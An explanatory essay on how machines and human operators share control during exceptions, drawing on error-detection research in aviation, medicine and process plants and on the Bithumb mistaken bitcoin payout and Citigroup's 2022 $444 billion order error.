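# Handling Exceptions When People and Machines Share Control: Undetected Human Errors and Automatic Takeover

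## Exceptions, human errors and the ways a machine can respond

In airliners, modern cars, hospitals, trading rooms and nuclear power stations, a human operator and a computer often share control, and either can act. The operator may be a pilot, driver, clinician, trader or control-room worker. Written procedures and programs normally settle who does what. An exception is a situation they were not written to handle, such as a pump failing, a sensor freezing or the operator pressing the wrong pedal. Exception handling is everything the operator and machine do in response. The difficult design question is when the machine should leave the response to the operator, when it should stop the operator, and when it should act in the operator's place.

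### Exceptions in a program

The term comes from programming. Some languages could already trap errors in the 1960s, but John Goodenough wrote in a 1996 newsgroup post that he believed his 1975 paper, *Exception Handling*, was the first to propose the term and discuss the idea in full. The paper starts from an operation, such as reading a record from a tape, and its invoker, the part of the program that called for the record. If the record is damaged, the operation could try again, return what it has, or give up. The right choice depends on what the record is for, which the operation has no information about. So the operation raises an exception, meaning that it reports the condition to the invoker, and the invoker handles it. Under Goodenough's rule, the operation that detects a problem may not decide alone what happens next.

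The handler closest to the problem usually runs first. If it cannot repair the condition, it passes the exception up to the code that called it, which has more context. Handling ends in either termination or resumption. In termination, the handler abandons the operation, often after undoing its partial effects (closing files, restoring data to a consistent state). In resumption, the operation continues from where it stopped. Goodenough wanted programmers to declare which ending each exception required or allowed, so that a compiler could catch violations. Most later languages, including C++, kept only termination. Experience favoured that choice. Xerox's Cedar/Mesa system had half a million lines of code written by people who liked resumption, but after ten years only one use of it remained.

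Physical systems leave less room for error because many of them cannot safely stop immediately. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge distinguished processes that can simply shut down from those that a person or machine must first stabilise, such as an aircraft in flight.

### When the handler is a person

A handler in a program is prewritten code that runs whenever the exception reaches it, but a person may be out of the room or busy with another screen. A list of common pitfalls from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), includes assuming that an operator will always be there, notice the problem and act at once. People also need time to work out what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in a quarter to half an hour before taking over the controls, to get a feel for what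 the process was doing.

People make errors, but they also have some ability to deal with events nobody foresaw. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological Interface Design*, divide events into three kinds. Operators know familiar events from experience. Other events are rare, but designers have anticipated them and built in a procedure or an automatic controller. Unanticipated events have no built-in answer, so operators must improvise one. Antunes (2011), in *BPM and Exception Handling*, makes much the same division for office software that routes orders and claims through an organisation. The software can handle exceptions that somebody predicted, but "true exceptions", for which the organisation has no plan, rules or knowledge, need human judgement. Antunes proposes a "control switch" that moves control to people and returns it to the software once work is back to routine.

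Vicente and Rasmussen call unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. The Danish research programme on which they build drew on reviews of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air-transport accidents, so the claim has some support, but the line between anticipated and unanticipated events is less sharp than it suggests. The manual covers a failed pump, but it may not cover a pump that fails while its gauge is out for repair. Whether that event counts as anticipated depends on how much detail one uses to describe it.

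### When the person's action is the exception

Psychologists commonly classify errors by intention, as James Reason does in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A slip is a right intention carried out wrongly, as when someone who wants toast switches on the kettle. In a lapse, the person forgets to do something they intended to do, such as post a letter. A mistake is a wrong intention carried out as planned, usually because the person has misread the situation. For example, a traveller who misreads the timetable may reach the station when planned, but an hour after the train has left. The severity of the outcome doesn't show which type of error occurred. Reason argues that circumstances largely determine severity, and that a fatal accident may begin with the same kind of absent-minded slip as a harmless one.

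An undetected error is one that the person who made it does not notice while it can still be corrected. Any of the three types can go undetected, but mistakes are especially hard to notice because everything seems to be going to plan. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) says that people detect their mistakes only afterwards, from the consequences. Vicente and Rasmussen add that slips are the main weakness in routine work, whereas mistakes limit performance more in unanticipated events. The errors that are hardest to notice therefore occur where designers have prepared least.

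A machine has no access to the operator's intention, but if it has a model of the task, it can look for errors by comparing what the operator does with what should come next. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, defines errors as departures from such a model and separates their observable form (a step left out, repeated or taken too early) from their mental cause. The comparison works when the right way to do the task is known and the operator knows it too, which is why Bolton's scheme deals mainly with slips. In an unforeseen situation, the model may be wrong and an operator who departs from it may be right. Bainbridge preferred to check the effects of actions, except where the order of steps matters, because checking effects does not assume a particular strategy.

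Goodenough's rule works because the invoker has more information than the operation that detected the problem. But if the problem is the operator's own undetected error, the machine would be referring it to the person who made it. Asking is still useful after a slip, because the operator knows what they meant to do and may notice the discrepancy at once. After a mistake, the intended action is itself wrong, so the operator may sincerely confirm it.

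### One wrong entry, from keyboard to court

Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) argue in *Behind Human Error* that detecting errors and recovering from them matter as much as preventing them. An accident at the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb shows why, because one wrong entry can be traced nearly minute by minute.

At 7 p.m. on 6 February 2026, a Bithumb employee entered the prizes for a promotional draw. Bithumb meant to pay 249 winners a total of 620,000 won, about $400, but the employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Bitcoin Cashed Out in a Rush After Error*. The payout became 620,000 bitcoins, worth about 56 trillion won by the figures in the same newspaper's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades*, or some 90 million times the intended sum.

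At the next stage, the check, comparing the payment with the prize budget or with the coins the exchange actually held would have exposed the error before it affected anyone's account. No check stopped the payment, so it proceeded to execution, and the exchange credited the accounts. Financial News' *Bithumb Sprayed 620,000 'Ghost Coins' with a Single Click* (2026) traces this failure to "book-entry" trading, in which customers trade balances in the exchange's own records, which can show coins that do not exist.

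The effect came when some winners began to sell and, at around 7:30 p.m., the price of bitcoin on Bithumb plunged. The exchange had discovered the error by 7:35, when it blocked trading and withdrawals on the accounts. Repair, the last stage, was quick for 99.7% of the coins, which Bithumb recovered the same day. Winners had already sold the other 1,788. Bithumb recovered most of that value too, in won or other assets, but at 4:30 the next morning about 125 bitcoins' worth was still missing and staff were contacting customers one by one. The Korea Times (2026) reported that Bithumb later reimbursed users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million). Disputes over some of the missing value went to court, where, Coin360 reports, judges found that a mistaken balance does not automatically entitle a customer to keep the proceeds.

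The point of no return in this case came between execution and effect. While the coins were in the winners' accounts, the exchange could correct its own ledger. Once a winner had sold them, another customer was involved, and the exchange had to resort to persuasion, compensation or a lawsuit. With a drug, the point comes earlier. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 (Reason's example of a slip in medicine) can correct the prescription until a nurse gives the dose. After that, it may be impossible to undo the error, and staff can only treat the patient.

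The time to accident is the time left before harm becomes unavoidable if nothing changes. At Bithumb it was less than half an hour. In a car it can be a second or two, which is too short for most of the responses available to an exchange.

### What the machine can do

A machine that detects an exception has a limited set of responses. They differ in how much authority they take from the operator.

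| Response | What the machine does | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Carries out the command, or lets the situation run, without comment | Operator |
| Warning | Gives a signal and leaves the action to the operator | Operator |
| Soft block | Stops the action unless the operator overrides the stop | Operator, after an extra step |
| Hard block | Stops the action and offers no override | Machine |
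| Takeover | Acts in the operator's place, unasked | Machine |
| Handback | Returns control to the operator, usually because it can no longer cope | Operator, ready or not |

The machine's authority increases with each response from doing nothing to takeover, and a handback returns all of it to the person at once. At Bithumb, a warning would have shown the employee the payout's value in won. A soft block would have held the payment until the employee confirmed that figure, and a hard block would have prevented any payout above the prize budget.

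Other lists divide the responses differently. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, citing Reason, includes "self-correct", which amounts to a small takeover, and "let's talk about it", which suits a word processor better than a car. Its "do nothing" means that the machine ignores an illegal input, which to the operator is a hard block with no explanation. The course also describes "forcing functions", which hold up an action until the user has corrected the problem. For example, after accidents in the 1980s in which Audis lurched out of "park", drivers had to press the brake before they could shift. The driver cannot override that block but can easily meet its condition, so it barely inconveniences a careful driver.

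Any of these responses can be wrong. A false intervention is a warning, block or takeover when the operator was right or nothing was amiss. A missed intervention is a failure to warn, block or take over when the situation required it. The operator often cannot tell a false intervention from a correct one at the time. HPOG's *Human error and non compliance*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres into a compartment. At 3,400 litres the flow stops, apparently because of the overfill protection. The compartment may already have been partly full, but the driver checked the sight glasses beforehand, so the probe may be faulty. It is also possible that the pump has failed and the overfill protection did not stop the flow. The driver cannot tell which explanation is right without further checks, but may override the system anyway.

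Designers can usually trade missed detections for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing how sensitive an alarm is. Reason observes that many systems tolerate false alarms on the principle of better safe than sorry, and that these then erode operators' trust in the warnings. Once an operator ignores warnings, a correct one is little better than none. False interventions also do more harm as the machine's authority increases. A false warning takes some attention, a false hard block prevents the right action, and a false takeover performs a wrong one. Woods and colleagues argue that people attribute error after the fact, when knowing the outcome biases their judgement, whereas a machine must identify an error before the outcome is known if it is to intervene in time.

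### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge's paper is about the operators who remain after automation, mainly in process plants such as chemical works. Designers may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but they still leave operators the tasks they could not automate, which tend to involve abnormal conditions. The operator's job therefore becomes watching the machine and taking over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder to do well.

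Operators who must take over from automation may have lost some of their manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of monitoring, a once-experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the process fades too, since people retrieve best what they use often, and an operator who has not been controlling the plant lacks a current picture of its state. Yet the call to take over probably means that something is wrong and unusual actions are needed, so the operator needs more skill than average despite having less. Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

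Monitoring an automatic system is no easier. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Automatic alarms must therefore do the monitoring, which leaves open who will notice when the alarms fail. Good automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. And if a computer is used because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen.

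Bainbridge's five-page argument relies on other people's studies, and those it cites on computer help have mixed results. In one pair of results, people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge took this to suggest that computer help works best when workload is high, and never recommended going back to manual control. The argument also applies much more to takeover and handback than to warnings and blocks, because an employee who enters payments every day does not lose that skill when a program checks the totals.

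Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She thought the machine should shut the process down when doing so is simple and cheap. If a failure allows several minutes to respond, an operator can work out what is happening and shut down by hand. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

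## How often people notice their own errors

How much a machine should do about human error depends partly on how many errors people catch without its help. There is little research on this. Bove (2002), in a dissertation on air traffic management, noted that there were many schemes for classifying errors but very little knowledge of how people detect them. Measured detection rates range from zero to almost 90%. Much of that variation comes from the methods, because a study can count only the errors that somebody noticed, whether the person who made them, a colleague or an observer.

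### Why slips are easier to notice than mistakes

To notice an error, people need something to compare it with, usually what they meant to do or what they expected to happen. Blavier, Rouy and colleagues (2005), in *Prospective issues for error detection*, use the example of making coffee. Someone who wants coffee but absent-mindedly makes tea has made a slip. The action conflicts with the intention, so they may notice when they pick up the teabag or take the first sip. Someone who boils the water before putting it in the coffee machine, believing this is necessary, has made a mistake. The action matches the plan, but the plan is wrong, so they can notice the error only if the outcome differs from what they expected.

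*Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) describes two cockpit incidents that show why some errors are easier to notice than others. One captain correctly understood a clearance to descend to 8,000 feet but entered 3,000 by mistake. The display didn't show the altitude the captain had meant to enter, so a second look could have exposed the error. Another captain, new to the aircraft, was waiting for the automatic callouts at 30 and 20 feet before raising the nose to land. The system omits those callouts if the aircraft is descending too fast. The captain heard nothing, as would be normal above 30 feet, and landed very hard.

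People can catch slips remarkably early. Typists may know that they have hit a wrong key without looking at the screen. Blavier and colleagues also describe reaction-time experiments in which the muscles for the wrong response begin to contract, too weakly to produce it, before the person gives the right one. Participants made ten times as many of these "error sketches" as full errors, and corrected every one. (An uncorrected sketch would have counted as an error, so the perfect score means little, but the ratio is striking.)

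To notice an error from its outcome, a person has to expect a particular result, be able to see the actual one, pay attention to it, and connect any difference with their own action. After a mistake in planning, the person believes the plan was sound and may look elsewhere for the cause.

Lapses are a separate problem, because an action that nobody took often produces no visible change. Something has to remind the person of it.

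### Diaries, laboratories and a hospital ward

The psychologist Abigail Sellen asked 75 people to report the errors they made during the day and how they noticed them. Her paper *Detection of Everyday Errors* (1994) uses nearly 600 of these errors to sort the ways of noticing into three broad categories. In action-based detection, people notice something wrong in the action itself. In outcome-based detection, the result surprises them. In the third category, a "limiting function" physically stops them, such as when a door won't open because they are using the wrong key.

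According to Alexander, people noticed 39.5% of the errors from their outcomes, 11.2% from the action itself and 7.6% from limiting functions. Another person pointed out 15.6%. The remaining 26.2% were lapses, which Sellen treated separately because people discovered them by remembering. People therefore caught about 84% of the recorded errors unaided. The diary can't show what share of all their errors people catch, because it contains only errors that came to the diarist's attention, which makes its detection rate 100% by construction.

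Alexander describes two laboratory studies, in which the experimenters knew the right answers and could count the errors that participants missed. Carl Martin Allwood (1984) had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They noticed 69% of their errors overall. They noticed 87% of their errors in carrying out a step, which resemble slips, and 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which are mistakes. Antonio Rizzo and colleagues (1987) gave 16 people search tasks in a database. They made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 of them, or 86%.

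Rizzo's results are less clear-cut than Allwood's. The researchers divided mistakes into rule-based ones, in which a person applies a familiar solution wrongly, and knowledge-based ones, in which a person works out a new problem and gets it wrong. In one condition, participants missed similar shares of each type of error: 16% of slips and lapses, 14% of rule-based mistakes and 18% of knowledge-based mistakes. In the other, the figures were 5%, 6% and 32%. The way people noticed their errors differed more consistently between types. They noticed most slips and lapses suddenly (72% in one condition and 82% in the other), whereas they more often noticed knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd.

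Both experiments probably overstate how often operators notice their own errors at work. The participants set their own pace, had only one task and were describing their thoughts aloud, which may itself help people notice errors. At the other extreme is a hospital study by Barker (1962), also summarised by Alexander, in which an observer watched nine nurses give medication and recorded 93 errors. None of the nurses noticed any of their errors, including one who made eight.

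Nurses on the ward had little to check their actions against. They worked from medication cards, and no later step compared the cards with the physician's order, so a nurse who followed a wrong card would not notice anything wrong. The largest group of errors, 37%, were doses that nobody gave. When patients suffered complications from the wrong medication, staff blamed the illness or a reaction to the drug. The investigators estimated about 51,000 errors over a full year, compared with 36 incident reports filed. Some of the 93 errors were minor, since Barker counted any dose given half an hour early or late, and a busy nurse might know a dose was late without thinking of it as an error. Even so, the gap is a good reason to distrust any error rate based on voluntary reports.

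### Errors that pilots reported

Alexander's own study, later published with Nadine Sarter, also used voluntary reports, though for a different purpose. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots report incidents confidentially, and in return the authorities usually waive penalties for unintentional violations. From 1,091 reports on passenger flights, Alexander selected 245 that described a specific crew error and how it was detected. About 20% of the errors were slips, 41% lapses and 39% mistakes.

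| Who noticed the error | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| Another crew member | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
| Other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

Pilots noticed a smaller share of their own slips than of their mistakes, which seems to contradict the laboratory work. But the differences between error types are not statistically significant, and most of the apparent contradiction comes from which errors were reported. A pilot who enters the wrong altitude and corrects it two seconds later has nothing to report, so the database contains only the few slips that got past the pilot. The controllers' share is large for a similar reason. Pilots have the most reason to seek immunity when a controller has already seen the violation. The table therefore can't give the proportion of errors that pilots catch,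 but it does show that many of the errors that became incidents went unnoticed until they reached the last safeguard, a person on the ground.

Controllers also have an advantage unrelated to vigilance, because they can compare the assigned altitude with the one on the radar screen. Many of the mistakes began with a misunderstanding between pilot and controller. If a pilot mishears an altitude and flies to it accurately, the instruments match what the pilot intended. Alexander points out that the pilot cannot detect this error by comparing actions with goals, because the goal itself is wrong.

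Alexander also separated rule-based from knowledge-based errors. Surprisingly, pilots noticed 12 of 24 knowledge-based errors themselves but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. Alexander's explanation is that people who are improvising know they might be wrong and look for evidence, whereas people applying a well-practised rule feel sure of it and don't check. If so, the danger is greatest when a new situation looks familiar, and somewhat lower when the operator knows it is new. This is plausible, but 24 cases are few, and Rizzo's participants showed the opposite pattern in one condition and almost no difference in the other.

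In 120 incidents, someone in the cockpit noticed the error and the report showed how. Routine checks exposed 37 errors, the result of an action (other than the aircraft's own behaviour) 27, checks prompted by suspicion 18, the aircraft's behaviour 17, alarms 16 and limiting functions 5. Alarms and limiting functions, which are designed to alert or stop the pilot, together exposed fewer than one error in five. The sample may understate how often alarms expose errors, because an alarm that works promptly may prevent the incident, leaving nothing to report.

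Alexander could match the cue to the error type for lapses, and routine checks were the main safeguard, exposing 17 of 36. A scheduled check can find a forgotten action even when nobody suspects a problem. But it may come late, which would explain why these lapses had already led to an incident.

### Errors that observers counted

An observer in the cockpit can record errors that the crew never notices. Airlines do this through line operations safety audits. In *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, Klinect, Murray and colleagues trace these audits to a project at Delta Air Lines in 1994. A trained observer, usually a pilot from the same airline, sits behind the crew on a scheduled flight. The crew may refuse, the observer records no names, and management and the pilots' association agree in advance that nobody will face discipline. Afterwards, a panel checks the records against the airline's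 procedures. The developers feared that without these safeguards crews would put on their best behaviour and the audit would be worthless.

Merritt and Klinect (2006), in *Defensive Flying for Pilots*, summarise audits of more than 4,500 flights at 25 airlines. Observers saw at least one error on about 80% of flights, and an average of about three per flight. Crews missed or did not respond to about 45% of the errors. Thomas and Petrilli (2004), in *Error Management Training*, cite observational studies in which up to half of errors went undetected.

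The 45% combines errors that crews overlooked with errors they noticed but left alone, which a designer would want to separate. A crew may leave an error alone because it seems harmless or because a later step will catch it. The audits also count deliberate shortcuts as errors, and a pilot who skips a step on purpose already knows it. The share of observed errors that crews overlooked must therefore be lower than 45%, though the audits do not show by how much. Observers miss errors too. They can see a switch in the wrong position, but they can't see a wrong belief until the pilot acts on it, so they probably undercount mistakes the most.

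For *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), Berman observed 60 flights at three airlines and tried to record every departure from written procedure, however small. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight, which was five times the average in the audits. The crews caught and corrected, or at least discussed, 18% of them, compared with 36% in an earlier set of audits and 63% in a flight simulator study. Dismukes and Berman suggest that their rate is lower partly because they included trivial deviations and partly because a simulator doesn't reproduce all the pressures of a real flight.

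Detection rates varied widely by type of error. Crews caught 25 of 33 failures of coordination with air traffic control, 14 of 18 errors on the panel that sets the autopilot's targets, and 32 of 62 errors in setting up aircraft systems. But they caught only 12 of 211 late or missing callouts and one of 113 omitted verifications. Dismukes and Berman think the difference may reflect how noticeable the consequences are. A wrong autopilot setting shows up on a display or in the aircraft's path, whereas a skipped verification looks much like one that found nothing wrong. Skipping it also removes a chance to catch the next error.

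Airliners rarely crash, so a detection rate of 18% does not mean that crews are in constant danger. Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences on about half of their flights and found that 89% of deviations had no discernible outcome beyond a slight weakening of the safeguards. Nine per cent led to an "undesired aircraft state", such as a wrong speed or an unstable approach. A machine that pointed out every departure from procedure would interrupt the crew about 15 times a flight, nearly always over something that made no difference, and pilots would soon learn to ignore it.

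### Whether a second person helps

David Woods (1984), as summarised by Blavier and colleagues, found that crews in nuclear control-room simulators readily detected errors in carrying out an action, but needed an outsider, a "new mind", to notice errors of diagnosis. People working on a problem tend to become fixed on their own picture of it and so don't revise that picture when the evidence changes.

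In a study of 36 marine engineers in a simulated supertanker engine room, about a quarter of the 86 errors they made were misidentifications of the fault. Alexander takes the results as support for the idea that operators accept a partial match between what they expect and what they see, then finish the task without looking for contrary evidence. A wrong diagnosis usually explains some of the readings, which is why the operator made it, but someone who arrives later has no commitment to it.

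There is some evidence that a second person can help catch mistakes. Blavier and colleagues cite work by Doireau and others (1997) in which other people detected about 30% of errors. They did better when they were experts, when they were present when the error happened, and when the error was a mistake rather than a slip.

Airlines have relied on this principle for decades. One pilot flies while the other monitors and is supposed to speak up when something is wrong. In *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, re-examined 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which it had cited the crew's actions. It identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures by one crew member to monitor or challenge another's error. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents.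 In 53 of the 70 cases, the unchallenged error was one the NTSB had already named as a cause of the accident.

Monitoring failed most often for the kinds of error that Woods's work would suggest. Crew members left unchallenged at least 28 of 51 tactical decision errors, such as continuing an unstable approach, and 13 of 19 cases in which a pilot flew to the wrong altitude or some other wrong target. They left unchallenged only 11 of 73 procedural errors and one of 13 errors in operating aircraft systems. The true numbers could be higher, because the records did not always show whether anyone had objected. The Board's categories don't match slips and mistakes exactly, but a bad decision is usually a mistake. A colleague who has heard the same briefing and watched the same instruments may well share the misunderstanding behind it.

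Rank also makes it harder to challenge errors. The captain was flying in more than 80% of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights, so it was usually the first officer who had to object. More than half of the first officers were in their first year in that position. The NTSB noted that a first officer may fear that questioning a decision will look like a challenge to the captain's authority. It is also hard to know when to object. Of the 28 unchallenged decision errors, 20 were omissions, typically a captain's failure to abandon an approach, and there is no single moment when it becomes clear that the captain has waited too long. In one accident, the first officer had concerns about the remaining fuel but did not express them in time.

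The evidence is weak because, in most cases, the investigators could not determine whether the monitoring pilot had missed the error or had seen it and stayed silent. The distinction matters a great deal for design, because a display might help a pilot who hasn't noticed the error, while a silent one needs the confidence to speak. Dismukes and Berman found that captains who were monitoring caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught only 12.1%. Captains' greater experience may account for part of the gap, but it seems unlikely that they notice more than twice as much, so some first officers were probably keeping quiet.

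The accident review also can't show how often monitoring fails, because it leaves out all the flights on which a timely challenge prevented an accident. In Alexander's incident reports, where the aircraft landed safely, the other crew member noticed the error in 42 of 224 cases.

Putting a stranger in the second seat is not enough either. Investigators knew whether the pilots had flown together before in 16 of the accidents, and seven of those happened on the pair's first flight together. Based on schedules from four airlines, the Board would have expected only 3% to 11% of flights to have a newly formed pair. Berman also recorded substantially more deviations among newly paired crews. The outsider in Woods's simulators brought a fresh view of the plant, which is different from being unfamiliar with one's colleagues. Crew members who know each other well may still need somebody from outside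 if they have shared every step of a wrong diagnosis.

Better shared information may also help crews notice errors. The other crew member noticed the error in 26 of 121 incidents on highly automated aircraft, but in only 7 of 124 on older ones. Alexander had expected the opposite, because in an automated cockpit one pilot can type an instruction into a computer without the other seeing it. Alexander suggests that additional displays of the target altitude may explain the difference. Another possibility is that the second pilot noticed these errors late, after they had become reportable.

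Some researchers have looked for ways operators could notice their own mistakes before the outcome reveals them. Kontogiannis and Malakis (2009), in *A proactive approach to human error detection and identification in aviation*, propose that pilots and controllers search for hidden assumptions in their understanding of the situation and decide in advance when to review a plan. The 14 experienced flight instructors and check captains whom Thomas and Petrilli interviewed described similar habits, such as expecting to make errors and watching for any divergence from their mental model of the flight. These ideas are sensible, but neither the proposal nor the interviews measured how many more errors such habits catch.

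The NTSB recommended more practice in challenging errors, and described a training exercise that could also serve as an experiment. In a simulator session, the flying pilot would deliberately make a procedural or decision error for the monitoring pilot to catch. The instructor would know about every planted error, whereas diaries, incident reports and cockpit observers can miss some. If the monitoring pilot said nothing, the instructor could ask afterwards whether they had noticed the error.

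## Citigroup's mistaken $444 billion order, 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The firm's systems produced hundreds of warnings and blocked more than half of the order, but $1.4 billion of shares were sold before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the rest. Two British regulators reconstructed the error almost minute by minute: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) list the controls the order passed and the limits the firm had set for them. Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings.

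### A wrong entry that looked right

The trader worked on the Delta One desk, which sells clients derivatives that track share prices. When a client trade exposes the desk to a fall in those shares, the desk sells some of the shares to offset the risk. That morning, a public holiday in Britain, the firm received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index, and the trader set out to offset part of the European risk.

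A spreadsheet tool that traders could use to work out the list of shares was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the trade directly into the desk's order system, PTE, using a ready-made index of 349 shares. PTE lets traders set the size of such a "basket" in either of two fields, one for its value in dollars and one for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each of which was worth about $7,684.

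This was a slip that a second look should have caught, because the trader knew the intended value and the screen had a field for the order's actual value. But that field relied on an outside price feed, which was down, so the software used a price of −1 and multiplied it by 58 million units to get −58,000,000. The trader saw the expected number (the minus sign may not have looked odd on a sale) and clicked "Execute" without checking other fields that showed the correct total. A blank field would have been safer, because the trader would have had to look elsewhere for the value.

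### 711 warnings in one window

PTE then compared the basket with its limits. Its hard blocks cancelled any single-stock order worth more than $2 billion or involving more than 200 million shares. Its soft blocks covered single orders above $50 million, orders above 30% of the stock's average daily trading volume, and baskets above $100 million in total.

At 08:56 a window opened with 711 messages, 65 about hard blocks and 646 about soft ones. It displayed 18 lines at a time, and traders could choose between two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", without scrolling down. The trader clicked the first without reading the whole list, dismissing all 646 soft warnings at once. The hard blocks still cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion.

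The most useful message, about the $100 million limit on total value, was one of the hardest to find. The basket was more than 4,000 times that limit, but because of the missing price data, the message stated only that the total "cannot be found". According to the PRA, it was also at the bottom of the list.

The number of warnings was a sign of an error, because a $58 million basket spread over 349 shares averages about $166,000 per share, far below the $50 million limit. But the window repeated much the same warning for one share after another. A single line comparing the basket with the desk's usual trades would have been more informative. Traders also had reason to treat the window as a nuisance. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a PTE warning and sent orders with unintended price limits. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with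 market data and price limits. A few months earlier, the firm's internal auditors had found that nobody in the European business was monitoring whether overrides of soft blocks were appropriate, so managers could not tell whether the blocks still made anyone reconsider.

A second window, "Final Trade Confirmation", gave the trader another chance to catch the error. It listed 291 remaining orders and correctly gave their total value as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". The regulators don't explain why, but if the window appeared with every order, as its title suggests, clicking "OK" may have been a habit. The trader had to approve a number the computer had calculated. Requiring the trader to retype the intended value might have worked better, because the software could then have compared the two.

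### Fourteen minutes of selling

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system. It rejected seven because data was missing or markets were closed for the holiday. It began selling the rest with an algorithm that splits each order into small pieces and spreads them over the day.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket entered in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
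| Cancelled by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Refused by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for sale | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Four automatic controls in CitiSmart suspended most of the orders while they were executing. One of them stopped sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile. That may have been sensible at the time, because normal price swings could have triggered the lower limit, but nobody reviewed the change afterwards, and the firm had no procedure that required staff to reverse it. At 15% the control suspended only eight orders. The PRA concluded that at 5% it would have significantly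 reduced the amount sold.

Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4% below its previous close. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader expected it to show that the desk had a $1.075 billion exposure that would gain from rising shares. Instead, it showed an $800 million exposure in the opposite direction, growing rapidly. The trader went back to PTE and found the error. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering it, and the firm lost $48 million.

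The trader therefore discovered the slip from its outcome, while checking someone else's work. Until then, the main limit on the damage was the algorithm's slow pace. In 14 minutes it sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it had accepted, so the trader could still cancel almost all of it.

Accounts of the case give different amounts because they count at different stages. Both notices report that the hard blocks removed $248 billion and $196 billion went on to CitiSmart. The FCA's press release gives $255 billion blocked and $189 billion sent on, because it counts the seven orders that CitiSmart refused as blocked. The PRA counts 65 hard-block messages, while the FCA counts 58 cancelled orders, some of which presumably broke both limits. Some small discrepancies remain. At $7,684.40 each, 58 million units come to almost $446 billion rather than $444 billion, and the regulators differ by a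 day on when the firm restored the 5% price limit.

### Why the monitoring teams missed it

Two teams were supposed to monitor for problems in real time. The first, the Algorithmic Service Desk, monitored orders from the firm's own traders. It had a vacancy and, because of planned leave, handed its duties to another desk at 08:48, six minutes before the trader entered the basket. The covering desk normally handled external clients' orders and didn't ordinarily monitor suspensions of internal ones.

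Over six seconds from 08:56:40, the covering desk's monitoring system received 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The system's display linked them to a single desk and trader, but nobody escalated them. The covering desk was soon answering clients' questions about the sudden fall in the market. Its staff called trading desks and checked news services to find the cause, although it was on their own system. A senior manager told them the cause after the trader had cancelled the order.

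The second team monitored all the firm's markets through software that passed on only some alerts. It passed on eight of the 234 suspension alerts from this basket. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

Filtering is a common remedy for too many alerts, but here it removed evidence of the problem's size. Eight suspensions might be a minor fault, but 234 from one basket, shown with their total value, would have been hard to ignore. The firm's review of a 2018 loss had found a related weakness in its monitoring tool, which did not rank alerts by value. Prompt action on the 284 alerts could have prevented much of the damage, because they arrived within seconds of the first sales and the algorithm sold an average of about $100 million a minute.

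### The limit that New York had

Both regulators say the main missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's Delta One desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same block in London would have cancelled all 349 orders before any of them left PTE. The control is crude, since $4 billion is almost 70 times what the trader meant to sell and a mistaken order for $3 billion would have passed, but this order was more than 100 times the limit. London's hard block on single orders was much less effective because the error was spread over so many shares that the average order was worth about $1.3 billion, below the $2 billion limit.

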